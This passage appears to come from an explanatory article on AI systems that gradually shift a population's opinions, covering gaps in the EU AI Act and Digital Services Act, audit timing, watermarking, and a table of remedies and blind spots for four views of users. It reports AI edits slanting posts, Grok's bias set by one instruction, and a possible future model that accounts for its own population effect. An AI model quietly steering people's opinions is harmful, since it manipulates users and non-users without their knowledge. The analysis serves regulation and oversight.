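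Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act is likely to cover AI edits that gradually shift a population's opinions. A slanted edit is usually neither illegal nor false, so it probably wouldn't count as disinformation. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a tool for improving posts isn't intended to do that, and the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. The Digital Services Act covers harm to elections and public debate, but researchers have not yet shown that slanted edits cause such harm.

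Gradual effects are hard to prove because no single output does much. In the network example, the eventual shift was nearly three times the effect of one edit. A regulator who inspected edits one by one might find none that justified action. A ban on manipulative techniques could also miss a model that makes everyone's posts slightly more enthusiastic, because the model need not deceive anybody. Yearly audits may also come too late for a chatbot that gets five major updates a year, or for Grok, whose bias depended on one sentence in its instructions.

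Regulators could fill part of this gap by requiring companies to report effects on populations as well as harmful outputs. A risk assessment could include results from held-out groups or an estimate of performative power over opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the EU will enforce even its present rules effectively, given the opposition of large technology companies. Still, the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the Digital Services Act by the end of August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

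The AI Act also requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. The marks could help developers keep AI-written text out of later training data, unless people remove them by rewriting the text.

### Remedies and blind spots

The four views recommend different remedies, and a developer or regulator who adopted only one of them would miss some kinds of influence.

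| View | Remedies it recommends | What it would overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Users are an environment | Predict shifts before launch, penalise unwanted ones, keep held-out groups and release in stages | Whether complaints are justified, and how people change their behaviour when they learn how the developer uses their data |
| Users are agents | Explain how feedback affects the system, give users controls, make it easy to leave and allow collective action | Influence too slight or gradual for users to notice, and people who are affected without using the product |
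| Users are a medium | Trace what spreads, measure effects on non-users, and mark AI-written text so that developers can filter it from training data | Harm in private conversations that users never pass on, and people's reasons for passing things on |
| No single system is acting | Hold the developer responsible and inspect its rewards, A/B tests and launch decisions | Steering that training produces without anyone choosing it, and any future model that takes its effect on the population into account |
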